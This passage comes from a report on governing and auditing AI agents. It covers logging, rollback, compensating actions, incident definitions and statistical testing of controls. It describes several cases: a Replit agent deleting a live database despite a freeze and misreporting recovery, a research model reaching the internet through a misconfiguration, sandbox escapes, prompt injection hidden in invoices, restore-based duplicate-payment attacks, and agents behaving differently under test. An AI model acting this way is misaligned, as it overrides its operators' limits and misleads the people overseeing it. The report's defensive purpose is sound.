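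Both the discovery of the breach and the notice were late. OpenAI took at least 29 days after documenting the breach to write to Services Australia, and the news took another nine days to reach the prime minister's office and the national cyber security coordinator. OpenAI apologised for its response in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), published on 28 September. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told a parliamentary inquiry on 6 October that "it is better to inform, even with partial information", and that OpenAI now notifies affected parties immediately.

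Any organisation whose agents can reach outside systems should keep logs that identify each outside system an agent has contacted, so that staff can quickly find out whom to warn. It should also set a deadline for the first warning, counted from the first credible evidence of an incident rather than from the end of the investigation.

### Shared accounts and helpers

An action record is of little use if it doesn't show who acted. Cloud Security Alliance's *More Than Two-Thirds of Organizations Cannot Clearly Distinguish AI Agent from Human* (2026) reports a survey in which 68% of organisations could not clearly tell an agent's activity from a person's. The way they set up accounts helps explain this. Respondents could give several answers, and 43% used shared service accounts for agents, while 31% let agents work under a person's identity. Only 36% gave agents a dedicated identity, according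 to Help Net Security's *Who owns AI agent access?*, and 12% did not know how their systems represented agents.

The survey was conducted online in January 2026 and received 228 responses from IT and security professionals. Aembit, which sells identity management for agents, paid for it and helped write the questions. The sample was not random, and even a random sample of that size would have a margin of error of about six percentage points either way. Respondents also had to decide for themselves what "clearly" meant. The figure is therefore a rough measure of how many security staff lack confidence in their records, but it is consistent with the answers about shared accounts.

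Many organisations also rely on logs to control agents. In the same survey, 39% reported "logging and post-action monitoring only" among their controls on sensitive actions. If those organisations cannot attribute an action to an agent, they may investigate the wrong person or suspend the wrong account.

The best remedy is to give each agent its own account. Some older systems accept only one account for everybody. For those, the company can keep the password in the gateway, which records which agent made each call. Investigators can then match the gateway's log with the system's log by time and call number, as long as nobody also uses the account directly.

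Helpers make attribution harder still. If five of them check invoices at once under one identity, nobody can tell afterwards which helper made which call. Each helper needs an identifier that the company never reuses, and its action records should also name the parent agent and the original task. The gateway should fill in these fields when it issues the helper's credential, because a helper could report the wrong parent. If the invoice agent sends the payments agent a request to delay a payment, the request should include the task number so that it appears in both agents' records.

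### When the stated reason is not the cause

Many models write out their reasoning before they act. This text is also model output and can leave out whatever actually caused the action, so logging it may not explain the action. Suppose the invoice agent emails a supplier twice in one day, and its reasoning mentions only the missing boxes. The real cause might be a hidden instruction in the invoice to send a second message.

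Investigators can test this by repeating the step in a sandbox, with and without the hidden line. They need several runs of each version because a model may respond differently each time. If the agent sends the second email in 18 of 20 runs with the line and 1 of 20 without it, the line is very probably the cause, even though the agent never mentioned it.

The test requires the model's version, its settings and the exact text it read, and it can't be run if the supplier has retired that version. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* reports that participants at a NIST workshop on AI incidents also saw the difficulty of reproducing an agent's behaviour as a problem for investigators. They still made it a priority to record activity in the model's reasoning. That is reasonable because the reasoning text can reveal a plan before the agent carries it out, and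 it often gives investigators a good first lead. The log should keep this text in a separate field from the observed facts.

### How much to keep, and for how long

Action records are small. If 200 agents each take 1,000 actions a day and each record is 2 kilobytes, the company stores about 146 gigabytes a year. If it also keeps the full text the model reads before every action, perhaps 200 kilobytes, that text takes up a hundred times as much space as the records.

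The US government has already tried keeping almost all of its logs. Federal News Network's *CISA wants agencies to maximize ‘insight’ from cyber data logging* (2026) quotes OMB's conclusion that storing vast quantities of logs "without clear utility" was neither feasible nor cost-effective for most agencies. OMB replaced its 2021 rules in May 2026, and CISA's guidance now distinguishes between data that staff must be able to search immediately, data they can retrieve more slowly, and data that nobody may alter. Agencies must keep logs searchable for at least six months and retrievable for at least a year.

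The Medicare case is a useful test of these periods. A portal that deleted its logs after 30 days would have had no record of the breach by the time OpenAI documented it. With 90-day retention, the logs from 19 June would have been deleted on 17 September, two days after staff confirmed the vulnerability. Six months would have been enough for this breach. But OpenAI told the Australian inquiry that it was reviewing its agents' testing as far back as November 2025, and by then the logs of a breach from that month would have been available only in the slower one-year store.

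The company could apply the same division to its agents. It should keep scope-change records for as long as it keeps the agent, in storage that prevents alteration, because these records are few and every investigation depends on them. Action records can follow the six-month and one-year periods. The company can delete full prompts and outputs much sooner, except those from tasks under investigation.

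OMB's memo *Ensuring Effective and Efficient Agency Logging and Network Visibility* (2026) requires agencies to report progress as a percentage of their systems. A company could similarly report the share of its agents whose actions it can trace to a manifest version and an approval.

Short limits also reduce the amount of personal data in the log. An invoice agent's prompts may contain names, addresses and bank details, so a complete log would duplicate the company's most sensitive records. ExecutiveGov reports that OMB required CISA's guidance to cover protection against collecting or exposing sensitive data. The action record for the email therefore contains the supplier's record number instead of its address.

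Hash chains complicate deletion, because removing personal data from an entry breaks the chain. The company can avoid this by storing the data separately and putting only a hash of it in the entry. The hash should also cover a long random value stored with the data. Without the random value, someone could recover an eight-digit account number by hashing all 100 million possibilities, which an ordinary computer can do in minutes. When the company deletes the data and the random value, the chain stays intact and the remaining hash reveals nothing useful.

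### NIST's plans for log management

NIST's guide to log management, SP 800-92, dates from September 2006. A draft revision, the *Cybersecurity Log Management Planning Guide* (2023), has not yet replaced it. According to NIST's *Log Management* project page, the revision covers only planning, not how to implement logging technology or use the data.

NIST Internal Report 8621, *NIST Workshop on SI Incident Management*, summarises a May 2026 workshop with more than 400 participants and describes plans better suited to agents. According to MeriTalk, NIST will examine how monitoring and logging should change to help people investigate AI incidents. This could lead to updates or additions to SP 800-92 on model life cycle events, measurements from running systems, the origin of data and components, and forensic evidence. Separate work could establish common practices for tracing what AI systems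 do. Life cycle events could include the scope changes described above, but NIST has not committed to a record format or set deadlines.

Participants also pointed out that preserving prompts, outputs and tool records for investigators conflicts with protecting the sensitive information in them. NIST has not yet published a solution.

Other companies may hold much of the evidence. ExecutiveGov reports that participants wanted contracts to include audit rights, notice of incidents and commitments to preserve evidence, because model providers and cloud companies may control the technical records. The invoice company's log records which model version it requested, but only the supplier can confirm which version answered. Before the company lets the agent email anyone, it should agree with the supplier on how long the supplier will keep those records and how quickly it will hand them over.

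## Rolling back a change and repairing its effects

Suppose that on 20 November an accounts clerk finds that the invoice agent has been overlooking split deliveries. It has emailed 14 suppliers about missing boxes that arrived on a second lorry, and one supplier has already issued a credit note for goods it had delivered. The company decides to withdraw the email tool, but that is only a small part of the work.

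The company has three things to reverse: the agent's definition (its tools, skills, memory, instructions and model), its authority (its credentials, its permissions and anything it has delegated), and its effects in the world, such as emails sent or payments made. Each has to be reversed separately, because restoring the definition leaves old credentials valid, and revoking the credentials does not recall an email that has already been sent.

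An agent's definition is the easiest part to reverse. *Revisable by Design* (2026) points out that a system can always roll back an agent's context by cutting off the later part, but can only partly roll back changes to the outside world. The survey *Always-On Agents* (2026) found that 27 of the 435 works it covered offered any form of rollback. Fewer still could reverse an effect such as a payment or a deletion.

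### The order of work

A rollback returns an agent to an earlier approved state and withdraws the authority it has gained since. The order of the steps matters because an agent that is still running can undo the rollback or do more damage.

| Step | For the invoice agent | Why it comes at this point |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Stop | The gateway refuses all its calls, and staff pause its program | An agent that merely loses a credential may look for another |
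| 2. Revoke | Staff cancel its permission to send email and any live credentials | A script or a thief could still use them |
| 3. End sub-agents | Its manifest allows none, so staff look for unapproved ones | A stopped parent cannot create replacements |
| 4. Preserve evidence | Staff copy its workspace, prompts and live tool definitions | The next step overwrites them |
| 5. Restore | Staff load the last approved manifest without the email tool | A faulty version could start again and cause new effects |
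| 6. Repair effects | Staff write to the 14 suppliers and deal with the credit note | The list of effects can no longer grow |
| 7. Retest | Staff run past invoices through it, including split deliveries | Restored parts may no longer work together |
| 8. Resume | The agent's owner approves the restart in writing | Somebody has to accept the remaining risk |

Staff should pause the agent's program rather than delete it, because deletion destroys its working memory. The same applies to sub-agents, whose workspaces may be the only evidence of what they did.

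Pausing one machine may not be enough to contain an agent. ExecutiveGov reports that participants at NIST's May workshop saw this as a gap in ordinary incident response, since an agent can act through many tools and connected services. They wanted containment based on what an agent is authorised to do. A gateway can provide this by refusing the agent's calls wherever its program is running.

Staff can revoke access quickly only if they know what to revoke. Saul (2026), who manages the AWS team that helps customers with security incidents, advises organisations to list each system's roles, keys, service accounts and delegation tokens before an incident. An agent's manifest should already contain most of these, but staff also have to look for credentials that the agent found or created. Saul also recommends working out in advance what the organisation can isolate without breaking production,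 and what harm doing nothing would cause. Pausing the invoice agent means some hours of manual checking, so the clerk should be able to do it without asking anyone.

The last approved manifest may be out of date. Somebody may have found a security flaw in one of its tools, or the supplier may have retired its model, so staff should check each item before loading it. The restored manifest also needs a new number, version 3, even though its contents match version 1.

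Some repairs are too urgent to wait for the sixth step. If the agent has sent a supplier's bank details to a stranger, the company should warn the supplier as soon as it has stopped the agent, while other staff continue with the rollback.

### How many actions a slow revocation allows

Revoking a credential does not always make it useless. Some services check only that the credential has a valid signature and has not expired, and never ask whether anybody has revoked it. If services keep accepting the credential until it expires, the largest number of actions anyone can take with it is

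*N* = *r*(*t* + *c*),

where *r* is the number of actions per minute, *t* is the number of minutes from the first unwanted action to revocation, and *c* is the number of minutes the credential has left at that point. At 30 actions a minute, the totals are:

| Time to revocation | Remaining credential life | Actions possible |
|---|---|---|
| 20 minutes | 60 minutes | 2,400 |
| 20 minutes | 5 minutes | 750 |
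| 5 minutes | 60 minutes | 1,950 |
| 5 minutes | 5 minutes | 300 |

With hour-long credentials, responding four times as fast prevents less than a fifth of the actions. Shortening the credentials prevents more than two thirds of them without anyone having to react quickly. But short credentials cannot make up for very late detection. Most respondents in the Zenity survey needed at least five hours, which would allow 9,000 actions before revocation.

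Stopping the agent's program usually ends its own actions sooner than the formula implies. The formula matters most if the stop fails, or if a script, sub-agent or thief has a copy of the credential. The rate *r* has to include the actions of everything using the credential, so five sub-agents that each take 30 actions a minute bring *r* to 150 actions a minute.

The assumption about expiry does not hold for every service. Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *ACRFence*, tried to reuse single-use approval tokens. A simulated service that checked only the signature accepted the used token in both attempts, while one that kept a record of used tokens rejected them all. Two attempts are few, but the result follows from how the services work. If every service checks a current record of revoked credentials, *c* is close to zero, and a 20-minute delay allows 600 actions.

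The invoice agent has much less exposure because each of its credentials lasts 60 seconds and works for a single message, and because it is limited to 20 emails a day. The daily limit caps the total no matter how slowly the company responds.

### Compensating actions

A compensating action is a new action that offsets an effect nobody can undo, such as a refund for a wrong payment. It does not put everything back as it was. For example, a supplier whose payment arrived late may have paid overdraft interest. For the 14 mistaken emails, the company can send corrections that name each invoice and withdraw the query, and ask the supplier that issued a credit note to cancel the note. If the agent had leaked bank details, the company could not offset the leak and could only limit the harm by helping the supplier change accounts.

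Database designers have worked with compensating actions since the 1980s. In a design called a saga, each step of a long job has its own compensating action. If a step fails, the system runs the compensating actions for the completed steps in reverse order, because later steps often depend on earlier ones. For example, if an agent has opened a supplier account and then placed an order on it, the system has to cancel the order before it can close the account.

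*POLAR* (2026) describes two systems that apply this idea to agents. SagaLLM creates the compensating actions when it plans the work and runs them in reverse order if something fails. STRATUS uses a separate undo agent, which keeps a stack of the actions taken and reverses them if the system's condition has worsened. A language model writes SagaLLM's recovery steps, so they may contain mistakes.

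It is safer for people to write the compensating action when they approve the tool. The grant for the email tool could state that an accounts clerk will correct a mistaken query within one working day. If reviewers cannot name a compensating action, they have a good reason to put the change in the restricted class. *Can You Undo It?* (2026) proposes a standard way to declare whether a tool's actions can be reversed, and the declaration also covers disclosure. It notes that MCP already lets a tool carry labels such as "destructive", but that MCP's specification warns against trusting labels from untrusted sources.

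A person or a separate program should make the repairs, because the suspended agent no longer has the authority and the fault that caused its mistaken queries could also affect its corrections. That person or program should log each compensating action with the number of the action it offsets, so that nobody refunds the same payment twice.

### When a restored agent repeats itself

Many recovery tools save an agent's state at intervals and return it to a saved point after a crash. Any email the agent sent after that point still exists, but the agent no longer has a record of sending it. If the invoice agent restarts with the mismatch still unresolved, it may well question the supplier again.

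The gateway's unique call numbers would not prevent this, because a restored agent writes a new request, which receives a new number.

Zheng and colleagues show how somebody could exploit the problem. A user asks an agent to send $500 to Bob. The agent makes up a reference number and completes the transfer, then asks a service that Bob controls to confirm receipt. The service returns a malformed reply that crashes the agent. The software restores the agent to a point before the transfer, and the agent pays again with a different reference number. The bank treats this as a new transaction, so Bob receives $1,000.

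Zheng and colleagues tested this with Claude Code, running on the open model Qwen3-32B, and a simulated bank. All ten runs with a restore produced a duplicate payment, and none of the ten without one did. The saved point came just before the payment, so the agent unsurprisingly tried to pay again, but the bank's check for duplicates failed every time because it relied on the reference number. The researchers also surveyed 12 agent frameworks and found reports of related problems in all of them, including resent emails and repeated charges.

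Zheng and colleagues propose keeping a record of irreversible actions outside the agent. After a restore, a small language model compares each new call with that record. If the call has the same meaning as an earlier one, the system returns the earlier result instead of repeating the action. If the recipient or amount differs, the system blocks the call until someone explicitly starts a new line of work. Zheng and colleagues have not yet built this system, and they acknowledge that the comparing model could make mistakes or be fooled. For the invoice agent, a fixed rule would serve the same purpose. Every query contains an invoice number, so the gateway could allow only one query per invoice.

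*Resume Means Resume* (2026) describes Crab, a system that gives a restored agent stored responses so that it does not repeat completed actions.

A restore can also bring back authority that the agent has already used. In another of Zheng and colleagues' examples, a manager approves the deletion of one customer's data. After the deletion, a malicious employee rewinds the agent to the moment of approval and has it delete a different customer's data with the same token. *Safe to Resume?* (2026) similarly distinguishes restoring an agent's state correctly from checking that the security facts in it are still true. A restored agent should therefore check with the policy decision point again before it acts on any approval in its memory.

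### Holding effects back until a task is finished

An organisation has less to repair if it delays the effects it cannot undo. *Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that treats a whole task as a transaction, a group of changes that either all take effect or none do. While the agent works, Cordon applies the agent's file changes to a temporary copy and holds its outgoing messages in an outbox. It also tracks which results the agent derived from which sources. At the end, it checks the task as a whole and either releases everything or discards it.

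Like a path policy, Cordon can catch problems that no single step reveals. In one example, an agent investigating an outage reads logs that contain a secret key, summarises them and prepares a message for colleagues. The summary, and therefore the message, may include the key. Cordon can follow the path from the logs to the message before anybody receives it.

Chen and colleagues tested Cordon on 45 risky tasks. With no protection, all 45 ended in an effect that broke the rules. Their adaptations of existing defences stopped 14 in time, and Cordon stopped all 45. In a separate test with five fixed sequences of actions, the median rollback took 4.17 milliseconds, and the agent passed all 15 checks of whether it could resume. Tasks took about a quarter less time with Cordon than without it, excluding time spent waiting for approval.

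The results are promising, but a system that missed one risky task in 20 would still have about a 10% chance of a perfect score on 45 such tasks. Cordon's rollback also covers only local changes. Once Cordon releases a message, it can only keep the records needed for a compensating action.

A company cannot delay the effects of every task. An agent that needs a supplier's answer before it can continue has to send its question right away. But the invoice agent does not need an immediate reply, so the company could hold its emails until late afternoon. A clerk who saw 14 queries about missing boxes in one batch might have noticed that something was wrong.

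### How well recovery works in practice

Hapuarachchi (2026), in *Exercised, Rarely Recovered*, looked for public evidence on recovery in 50 agent systems, of which 38 were in practical use or available for it and 12 were research systems. The search found 128 reports of someone using a recovery mechanism in real work. The run recovered fully in 19 and partly in 54. Recovery failed in 45, and the outcome of the other 10 was unclear.

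Mechanisms that restore an earlier state had the weakest results. Undo or rollback led to a full recovery in one of 15 reports, and resuming from a saved point in one of 27. Logs did better, with seven full recoveries in 25 reports and no outright failures, because they helped people find and repair the fault. None of the 38 practical systems offered compensating actions for effects outside the system.

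These figures are not failure rates, because for 98 of the 128 reports the only evidence from users was in public bug reports, and people rarely file one when undo works. AI models also did the initial classification, although Hapuarachchi then checked every result. In one case, a user of the coding agent Kilo Code found that its "revert" function undid the main agent's edits but not those of its sub-agents. In another, a user of Aider, also a coding agent, ran its undo command on a bad edit and also lost some of their own unsaved work. A company should therefore find out exactly what its rollback covers before it has to rely on it.

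The best-known case happened in July 2025, when the software investor Jason Lemkin was building an application with a coding agent from Replit. He had declared a code freeze, a period in which nobody may change the system, but the agent deleted his live database. It then reported that a rollback could not recover the data. Lemkin tried a rollback anyway and recovered it.

The freeze failed because it was only an instruction, and the agent still had permission to delete the data. The agent's wrong statement about recovery could have been just as harmful if Lemkin had believed it and begun to rebuild the records by hand. Staff should check the platform's backups instead of relying on the agent's account.

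In *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*, Singh reports, based on the company's own account, that OpenAI halted training and evaluation of its most capable models in September 2026 after an internal research model exploited a misconfiguration to reach the internet. OpenAI resumed on 1 October with additional safeguards and later said that it had barred internet access for this training. Three weeks after the restart, METR and Redwood Research reported several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal system. A retest should therefore look for other vulnerabilities as well as confirm that staff have fixed the known one.

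### What counts as an incident

An organisation's incident procedures often depend on whether an event meets a formal definition of an incident. According to Wallsten and Oh Lam, Anthropic and Microsoft both argued in comments to NIST that existing definitions do not fit an authorised agent that causes harm. The comments referred to the Federal Information Security Modernization Act (FISMA), a US law, and to NIST's incident response guide, SP 800-61.

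The first part of FISMA's definition of an incident covers events that endanger information or systems "without lawful authority", a phrase that fits poorly when the agent had permission to act. The second part covers violations of law, security policies or acceptable use policies. If a company's security policy requires agents to stay within their manifests, an agent that exceeds its manifest meets this part. The complaint is therefore strongest when an agent does harm without breaking any rule.

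*Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response*, published by NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA in October 2026, offers a new definition of a control incident. It is an event in which one or more agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise the policies, controls or security measures an operator uses to set the scope of the task or to keep people in oversight. These measures need not be written down. An action is uninstructed if neither the operator nor an attacker directed it. A near-miss is an event that carried a foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident but did not become one.

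A cybersecurity incident targets a system or its information, whereas a control incident originates from the AI system. An event can be both. The agencies' examples of control incidents outside computer security include unauthorised payments and unauthorised contact with outside parties.

Applied to the invoice agent, the two definitions give different results:

| Event | FISMA's definition | Control incident |
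|---|---|---|
| A hidden instruction in an invoice makes the agent email its supplier list to a stranger | Yes | No, because an attacker directed the action |
| With no such instruction, the agent writes its own email function to avoid the gateway and sends messages | Yes, if this breaks a security policy | Yes, if the action is significant |
| The agent writes the function, but the network blocks it | Possibly, as an imminent threat | Probably a near-miss |
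| The agent uses its approved tool to send 14 mistaken queries | Probably not | Probably not |

The last row is close to what Anthropic and Microsoft complained about, and the new definition does not resolve it. The agent was authorised to send queries, and its mistakes did not compromise any control on its scope.

NIST may fill this gap when it updates SP 800-61. Nelson (2026) explains in *800-61 and potential updates for AI cybersecurity incidents* that the current guide is for cybersecurity incidents. According to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*, NIST is considering a Part A on cybersecurity incidents that involve AI and a possible Part B on misuse, malfunction and other unintended actions that may cause harm. The 14 mistaken queries would fit Part B.

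When an agent starts sending strange emails, nobody yet knows whether a hidden instruction caused this or the agent chose these steps itself. The first response is the same in both cases, so the company should stop the agent and revoke its credentials, then classify the event once it has the evidence.

### The October 2026 practices for response and recovery

Three of the ten practices in the document from NIST, NSA and CISA cover response and recovery. According to National Law Review's summary, an organisation should preserve the model's weights, its environments, its logs and any tool calls that controls rejected during the response. It should automatically shut down the affected runs and pause similar agents, which may have the same fault. It should then revoke the credentials the agent accessed, rebuild compromised environments, and remove anything that would let the agent regain access,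 such as a backdoor in code or a hidden communication channel.

People should verify the key facts, and models from a different family should cross-check them, since a model from the same family might repeat the original mistake.

The agencies recommend recovering by rebuilding from verified copies of the model, the software around it and the tool settings. Before the restart, staff should confirm that monitoring, logging, network limits and shutdown mechanisms work. They should also show that the strengthened controls would have caught the incident, for example by replaying the agent's actions. The organisation then records the decision to resume and the risk it has accepted. If the incident happened during training, recovery should avoid reinforcing the behaviour or teaching the model to hide it better.

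The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* recommends that organisations have shutdown policies for monitor outages and monitor tampering, as well as for unintended activity. The monitor policies are worth copying because an agent without a working monitor may do a lot before anybody notices.

The invoice company could replay the 14 deliveries through the restored agent several times and check that it reports no missing boxes. If the agent still overlooks split deliveries, the fault was already present in version 1, and removing the email tool has only hidden it. The agent would keep reporting false mismatches to accounts staff, who might themselves question the suppliers.

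The practices are voluntary, and the agencies wrote them mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents with little supervision. They may also apply to companies that only use such agents, but those companies cannot carry out some of the steps themselves. For example, the invoice company would have to ask its supplier to preserve the weights of a model that runs on the supplier's service.

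Companies whose agents read outside documents also need their ordinary cybersecurity procedures, because the new definition does not cover actions that an attacker's hidden instructions caused. Parnes's criticism that the practices leave victims dangerously exposed is too harsh in one respect, because the agencies recommend notifying everyone whose systems an agent compromised, including those that were not its final target. But the recovery steps concentrate on making the agent safe to restart and give the invoice company little help with the credit note, which its staff will have to settle with the supplier.

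## Testing and auditing the controls

Suppose an auditor examines the controls on the invoice agent in January 2027. A written company rule limited the agent to 20 emails a day, and the gateway's saved settings contain the same number. This is good evidence about the control's design, but it does not show that the gateway applied the limit on every day the agent could send email.

### Design and operation

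Auditors judge a control's design and its operation separately because each needs different evidence. A control is well designed if it would achieve its aim when it works as intended, and it operated effectively if it worked throughout a stated period. *Response to Consultation*, which the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) sent to international financial regulators in July 2026, recommends that organisations collect both kinds of evidence before they rely on an agent. AIUC runs a certification scheme for agents and discloses its commercial interest in such checks.

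| Control | Evidence of good design | Evidence that it operated |
|---|---|---|
| Approval gate | Rules on who may approve what | Dated approvals for a sample of changes, each from before the change |
| Gateway limits | Settings that match the manifest | Every version of the settings in the period, and records of refused calls |
| Drift comparison | A list of the fields it compares | A report for each scheduled run, with the number of values checked |
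| Log | A hash chain with outside copies of the newest hash | Successful checks of the chain, and matches with other systems' logs |
| Rollback | A written procedure with named staff | Timed rehearsals and records of real rollbacks |

A control may have no record of operating because nothing ever triggered it. If the invoice agent sent eight emails on its busiest day, an auditor cannot tell from its logs whether the gateway would have blocked a twenty-first. The auditor would need results from tests that staff ran while the tool was live, such as a weekly test in which a test agent tried to send 21 messages to a dummy mailbox.

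Oswal and Cadeddu's verification program checked nothing for fifty days, but an auditor who read only its specification might have passed it.

### A test for each step

Staff can run most of the following tests on a copy of the agent, with the same gateway rules and alerts as the live one:

| Step | Test | What a failure looks like |
|---|---|---|
| Record | Add an unlisted tool | The agent can use it, or the gateway blocks it but nobody notices |
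| Approve | Change one word in an approved tool's description | The approval still holds because the gateway checks only the tool's name |
| Approve | Request a change and approve it from the same account | The system accepts the approval |
| Enforce | Switch off the policy decision point, then try to send an email | The email goes out |
| Delegate | Have a helper request a permission its parent lacks | The helper receives it |
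| Log | Delete an entry from a copy of the log | The checking program reports no break |
| Trace | Follow a sample of live permissions back to their approvals | An approval is missing, has expired, covers another version or came after the change |
| Undo | Withdraw a tool and time the rollback | The tool leaves the list, but its old credential still works |

Each test of whether the gateway blocks a call should also include a permitted call, because a gateway that refused everything would otherwise pass. Tests of an approved component should change its description, package and host one at a time to show which of the three the gateway checks.

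The drill with an unlisted tool should continue until somebody responds to the alert, and the staff on call should not know about it beforehand. A drill that ended when the alert arrived would have counted OpenAI's response before the Hugging Face attack as a success, even though OpenAI's staff saw no need to stop the test.

A rollback rehearsal should include an action that affects something outside the agent. For example, staff could let the test copy email a dummy supplier, restore the copy to a point before the email, and see whether it sends the message again. Someone who did not build the agent should follow the written procedure, since the builders may fill gaps in the instructions from memory.

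In a 2026 commentary for SC Media, Ziv Karliner, chief executive of Pillar Security, recommends testing what an agent does when its task is blocked, a tool fails or it reads outside content meant to redirect it. Testers could give the invoice agent a task that only a supplier can resolve, withhold the email tool, and see whether the agent reports the problem to accounts staff or looks for another way to reach the supplier.

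Karliner also argues that tests should cover what other software does with an agent's output. His company's researchers presented seven cases in which restricted coding agents escaped a sandbox through trusted programs outside it. The invoice agent's reports go to the accounting application, so testers could put a web link or a spreadsheet formula in a report and check that the application does not open or run it.

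These tests check whether the agent tries to exceed its scope and whether the controls stop it. Testers can check the controls without the agent's cooperation by sending the forbidden call to the gateway themselves. If the gateway applies a fixed rule, sending the same call 300 times shows little more than sending it once, so testers should try many kinds of forbidden call.

### How much a clean test run proves

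An agent's own behaviour varies from run to run, so repeated trials are more useful there. Suppose an agent exceeds its scope in a fraction *p* of tasks. The chance that *n* independent trials contain no failure is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n* when *n* is large.

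The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. With 300 clean trials, as in the earlier example of email drafts, the upper bound is about 1%. At that rate, an agent that handles 1,000 invoices a month could still exceed its scope almost ten times a month.

One failure in 300 trials raises the bound to about 1.6%. To support "below 1%" with one failure, testers would need about 475 trials, and they should choose the number before they start. If they keep adding trials until the result looks good, the 95% confidence level no longer holds. If the team fixes the fault, the count should start again, because the earlier trials tested a different version of the agent.

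The calculation is weaker for agents because their trials are seldom independent. Testers often write a few scenarios and reword each one several times. An agent that handles one wording safely will probably handle the others safely too, so the extra trials add less information than their number suggests. If each scenario has *m* versions and the correlation between their results is *ρ*, the equivalent number of independent trials is roughly

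*n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*).

If 30 scenarios are each tested in ten versions, and results within a scenario have a correlation of 0.5, the 300 trials provide about as much information as 55 independent trials, and the upper bound on the failure rate rises from 1% to about 5.5%. If the versions of a scenario always give the same result, the 300 trials are equivalent to only 30, and the bound is 10%. The correlation can't be estimated from a run with no failures, so a cautious auditor should count scenarios rather than trials.

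The assurance company LRQA advertises that agents certified under AIUC's scheme undergo thousands of adversarial simulations every quarter. If 3,000 independent simulations produced no failures, the upper bound on the failure rate would be 0.1%. If those simulations were variations on only 50 attacks, a cautious bound would be 6%. A buyer should therefore ask how many distinct attacks the testers used. The bound also applies only to the attacks tested, and a real attacker may use one that the testers never considered.

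Changes to the agent also reduce the value of old results. If the supplier updates the model after 200 of 300 clean trials, only the last 100 apply to the current version, and the bound is 3%. Adding a tool has a similar effect, because trials of the invoice agent before it had an email tool did not test whom it would email.

Agents may also behave differently when they recognise a test. If an agent behaves well only in tests, increasing the number of clean trials from 300 to 3,000 provides no more reassurance. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies recommend varying the tools available, the presence of other agents and the timing of the evaluation. An organisation can also compare how often the gateway refuses the agent's calls in tests and in live work. If the gateway refuses one call in 10,000 during tests but 20 in 10,000 during similar live work, the tests are poor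 predictors of the agent's live behaviour.

The six agencies warn that current evaluation methods may be sensitive to small changes in wording and only partly reflect real conditions. They say these gaps make it nearly impossible to reliably validate an agent's security. This is a good reason to rely more on controls outside the agent, which testers can check directly, than on a low failure rate in trials.

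### Tracing permissions back to approvals

The same arithmetic works better for records, because an auditor can choose them at random. Suppose a company has 200 agents with 15 permissions each, 3,000 in total. If the auditor traces 60 random permissions and finds a valid approval for every one, the upper bound on the unapproved share is about 5%, or 150 permissions. If 60 of the 3,000 lacked approval, the sample would have a 30% chance of missing them all.

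A program can compare all 3,000 permissions with the manifests, so people should use their sample for questions a program cannot settle, such as whether the approver had the authority to decide, whether the evidence supported the decision and whether the agent still needs the access. They should also examine every permission to make payments, delete data or send information outside the company, because a random sample may contain none of them.

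The auditor should draw the sample from the live systems, not from the list of approved changes. The six agencies similarly recommend periodically comparing the register of agents with the agents that are running. The auditor should also draw a separate sample from expired and withdrawn grants and check that they no longer work in the live systems. For the invoice agent, the auditor would try the old email permission and confirm that the mail server rejects it.

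### Measures worth keeping

The most useful measure is the share of live scope with a valid approval. If 2,970 of 3,000 live permissions have one, the share is 99%. But the remaining 30 could include access to the payment system, so the company should report unapproved permissions by risk class. The share covers only what the inventory found. It would also be a meaningless 100% if a program automatically added every new permission to the manifest.

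A high share also does not show how much the approved permissions allow. An agent with one broad permission may be more dangerous than one with 20 narrow ones. AIUC suggests tracking the number and type of financial actions an agent can start, the value and speed of its transactions, and the sensitivity of the records it can read.

The time from expansion to detection can be measured only for expansions that somebody found. Suppose a company detects nine expansions after ten minutes each but misses a tenth. Its average is ten minutes until it finds the tenth after 90 days, when the average jumps to nine days and the median stays at ten minutes. The company should therefore also report the longest time, and regularly plant harmless test changes at recorded times. The share of planted changes that staff find is a better guide to what they miss than any average detection time.

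The time to revoke should run from the decision to withdraw access until the last service refuses the credential. Measuring only until the credential is cancelled gives too low a figure, because some services accept it until it expires. Rehearsals on a weekday morning may also give a shorter time than the company would achieve at night.

The number of expired grants still active should be zero, and a higher number means that something failed to remove them. But a company can also reach zero by renewing grants automatically or giving them distant expiry dates, so it should record how many grants it renewed and how many of those the agent had used.

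Approval and refusal rates are the hardest to interpret. A 98% approval rate may mean that reviewers are careless or that agents' owners filter out bad requests before review. A high refusal rate may reflect careful reviewers or a badly configured agent that keeps asking for the same tool. Adding a few deliberately unsafe test requests to the queue helps distinguish these cases. If reviewers approve four out of ten, the problem is serious whatever the overall approval rate, although ten requests are too few for a precise estimate. The system must prevent approved test requests from taking effect.

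### What a SOC 2 report or ISO certificate covers

A SOC 2 Type 1 report gives an auditor's opinion on the design of a provider's controls on a particular date. A Type 2 report also covers whether the controls operated effectively over a period, often six or twelve months, so a buyer concerned about agents that expand their scope should ask for Type 2.

Even a clean SOC 2 Type 2 report may reveal little about an agent. The report covers the system the provider describes in it, which may not include the agent. According to Zeltser's *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, SOC 2 covers general controls but not agent-specific risks such as unauthorised actions. A provider's general change controls can still apply to its agent, but the buyer has to check that the auditor included changes the agent made to itself.

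Certificates under ISO/IEC 27001 and ISO/IEC 42001 cover an organisation's management system, not a particular agent. UL Solutions' *AI Management System Certification Service Terms* (2026) say that its ISO/IEC 42001 certificates do not certify any AI system or its outputs. The result "applies only at the point in time and scope assessed", although a certificate is typically valid for three years, with surveillance audits at least once a year.

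The contract also requires a customer to notify UL Solutions before deploying any material change that could affect its ability to meet the requirements. Examples include changes to models, data, intended purpose, operating environment and important outside providers. If the customer fails to give notice, the certificate is no longer valid.

The examples do not include tools or permissions, but the invoice agent's email tool changed the agent's purpose, so adding it would probably have required notice if the certificate covered the agent. An agent that added such a tool during a task would leave the company no time to give notice. A certified company should therefore agree with UL Solutions beforehand on which kinds of change require notice, and make its gateway block those changes until someone has given it.

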